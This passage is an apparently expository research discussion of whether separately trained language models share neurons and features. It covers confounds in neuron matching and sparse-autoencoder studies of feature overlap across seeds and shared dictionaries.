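Two models may share neurons because they learned from some of the same documents. Large collections of web text overlap, so even models from different families are not fully independent. But identical training data doesn't guarantee many matches, because the Pythia-160M copies also had identical data and matched far less often than the GPT-2 small copies. If the overlap stays the same within a family, it is more likely to change the number of matches at every size than to change the exponent. Researchers could measure the effect of overlap by training networks of the same design on two separate halves of a corpus and comparing matches within and between the halves.

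A few tokens with extreme activations can also create high correlations. If two neurons both rise 50 standard deviations above their usual level on the first token of every 512-token text, their correlation would be 0.83 even if they were unrelated on the other 511 tokens. Gurnee and colleagues excluded the BOS token from their correlations for GPT-2, so the universal neurons that respond to it must also be correlated on other tokens. Dravid and colleagues removed special tokens such as the class token from the image models, but don't describe removing any for text. The shuffled test can't detect this problem, because shuffling misaligns the two models' first tokens along with all the others. Repeating the matching without the first few tokens of each text would detect it.

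Some models also leave open what counts as a neuron. Qwen2.5 has gated MLP layers, which multiply two numbers for each hidden coordinate:

$$m = \phi(W_{\text{gate}}\,h)\odot(W_{\text{up}}\,h)$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The neuron could be the gate $\phi(W_{\text{gate}}h)$ or the whole product $m$, and one can match a neuron in another model when the other doesn't. Suppose a gate opens on every comma, and the other factor is 2 for half of the commas and −2 for the rest. The gate would correlate perfectly with an ordinary comma neuron in OPT, while the product would have a correlation of zero. Dravid and colleagues define neurons only for ungated layers, so we can't tell from their definition which they used for Qwen2.5. The choice could change the number of matches with Qwen2.5, but it can't explain the sublinear trend in general, because Pythia and OPT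 have ungated layers and show the same trend.

### Whether features show the same shrinking share

The share of matches might fall with network size only when neurons are compared. If larger networks store the same features but mix more of them in each neuron, a smaller share of their neurons would match. Comparing features instead of neurons should then remove the trend.

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to attempt this. An autoencoder of the TopK type turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of numbers, keeps only the $k$ largest, and reconstructs the vector from them:

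$$\hat x = D\,\operatorname{TopK}(Ex+e)+d$$

The matrices $E$ and $D$ and the vectors $e$ and $d$ are learned. Each number in the list is called a latent, and researchers hope that each latent represents one feature. The full set of latents is a dictionary of the model's features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested whether this dictionary depends on the autoencoder's random seed. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer of the same language model, with the same data in the same order. They paired the latents one-to-one by their weights, once using the encoder $E$ and once using the decoder $D$. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

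| Model | Latents | Share of features found by both seeds | Approximate number shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% | 13,800 |
| Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 30% | 39,300 |

The last column is the share multiplied by the number of latents. The larger dictionary has more shared features, but they make up a smaller share of its latents. Dravid and colleagues found the same pattern for neurons.

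The resemblance is only partial, because this experiment compares two autoencoders trained with different seeds on the same language model, not two language models. When only one autoencoder finds a feature, the difference comes from the autoencoders' training and isn't evidence about whether another language model has that feature.

The fall from 42% to 30% also does not isolate the effect of model size, because Paulo and Belrose gave larger models proportionally larger dictionaries. On Pythia-160M alone, increasing the number of latents also reduced the overlap, so at least part of the fall could come from the larger dictionaries. Having more neurons may likewise reduce the overlap between networks, if a network with more neurons divides its inputs more finely and has more ways to do so.

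Overlap between seeds also fell when more latents could be active at once and rose with longer training. It was higher for ReLU autoencoders with a penalty on total activation than for TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies that found over 90% agreement between seeds on GPT-2 used ReLU autoencoders and smaller dictionaries.

The share of latents that matched stayed almost the same when Paulo and Belrose gave each latent its best partner instead of a one-to-one partner, because most latents had the same partner under both rules. The similarity scores also formed two fairly distinct groups, one of close counterparts and one of nearly unrelated pairs. The scores for GPT-2 neurons don't separate this way, which helps explain why their match share depends so much on the threshold.

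Some features without a counterpart had clear explanations, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so not all of them were noise. When Paulo and Belrose compared dictionaries trained with nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a dictionary still appeared in none of the others. A dictionary from one training run is therefore incomplete, and comparing separately trained dictionaries of two language models would underestimate how many features the models share.

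*SharedSAE* (2026) avoids this problem by using one dictionary for several language models. It also compares two Qwen3 autoencoders with different seeds, with a correlation score of 0.770 for best partners and 0.871 for mutual best partners. The mutual score is higher because it excludes pairs in which only one latent is the other's best partner. These scores measure how similar the paired latents are, so they can't be compared with the 30% and 42% shares.

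The paper matched the raw coordinates of the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to, across different models. The median absolute correlation between a coordinate and its best match was only 0.14. Leaving out the coordinates with extremely large activations didn't change this, so a few outliers don't explain the low correlation. Unlike MLP neurons, these coordinates have no function acting on each one separately to give it a distinct role, so there is less reason for them to match.

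The models agreed much more with the shared dictionary. One model's latents, with only a change of scale, explained 69% to 74% of the variance in another's across the six pairs of models. More flexible mappings between separately trained dictionaries explained 66% to 70%. The paper also encoded activations with one model's encoder and decoded them with another's decoder. The share of predictive performance recovered by the reconstruction fell by only about 0.015, but the divergence from the original model's predictions roughly doubled, from 0.27–0.32 to 0.45–0.65. The models' codes were therefore similar but not interchangeable.

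These results show that models can have much in common even when their individual coordinates hardly match. They don't show that the models would have arrived at the same dictionary independently, because the autoencoder was trained to find one that worked for all of them. They also don't show how the shared part changes with model size. Researchers could test this by training shared dictionaries for pairs of small, medium and large models, first with the same number of latents at every size and then with a number proportional to model size. If the share of common features stayed constant in the first experiment and fell in the second, the growing number of latents would explain the fall.
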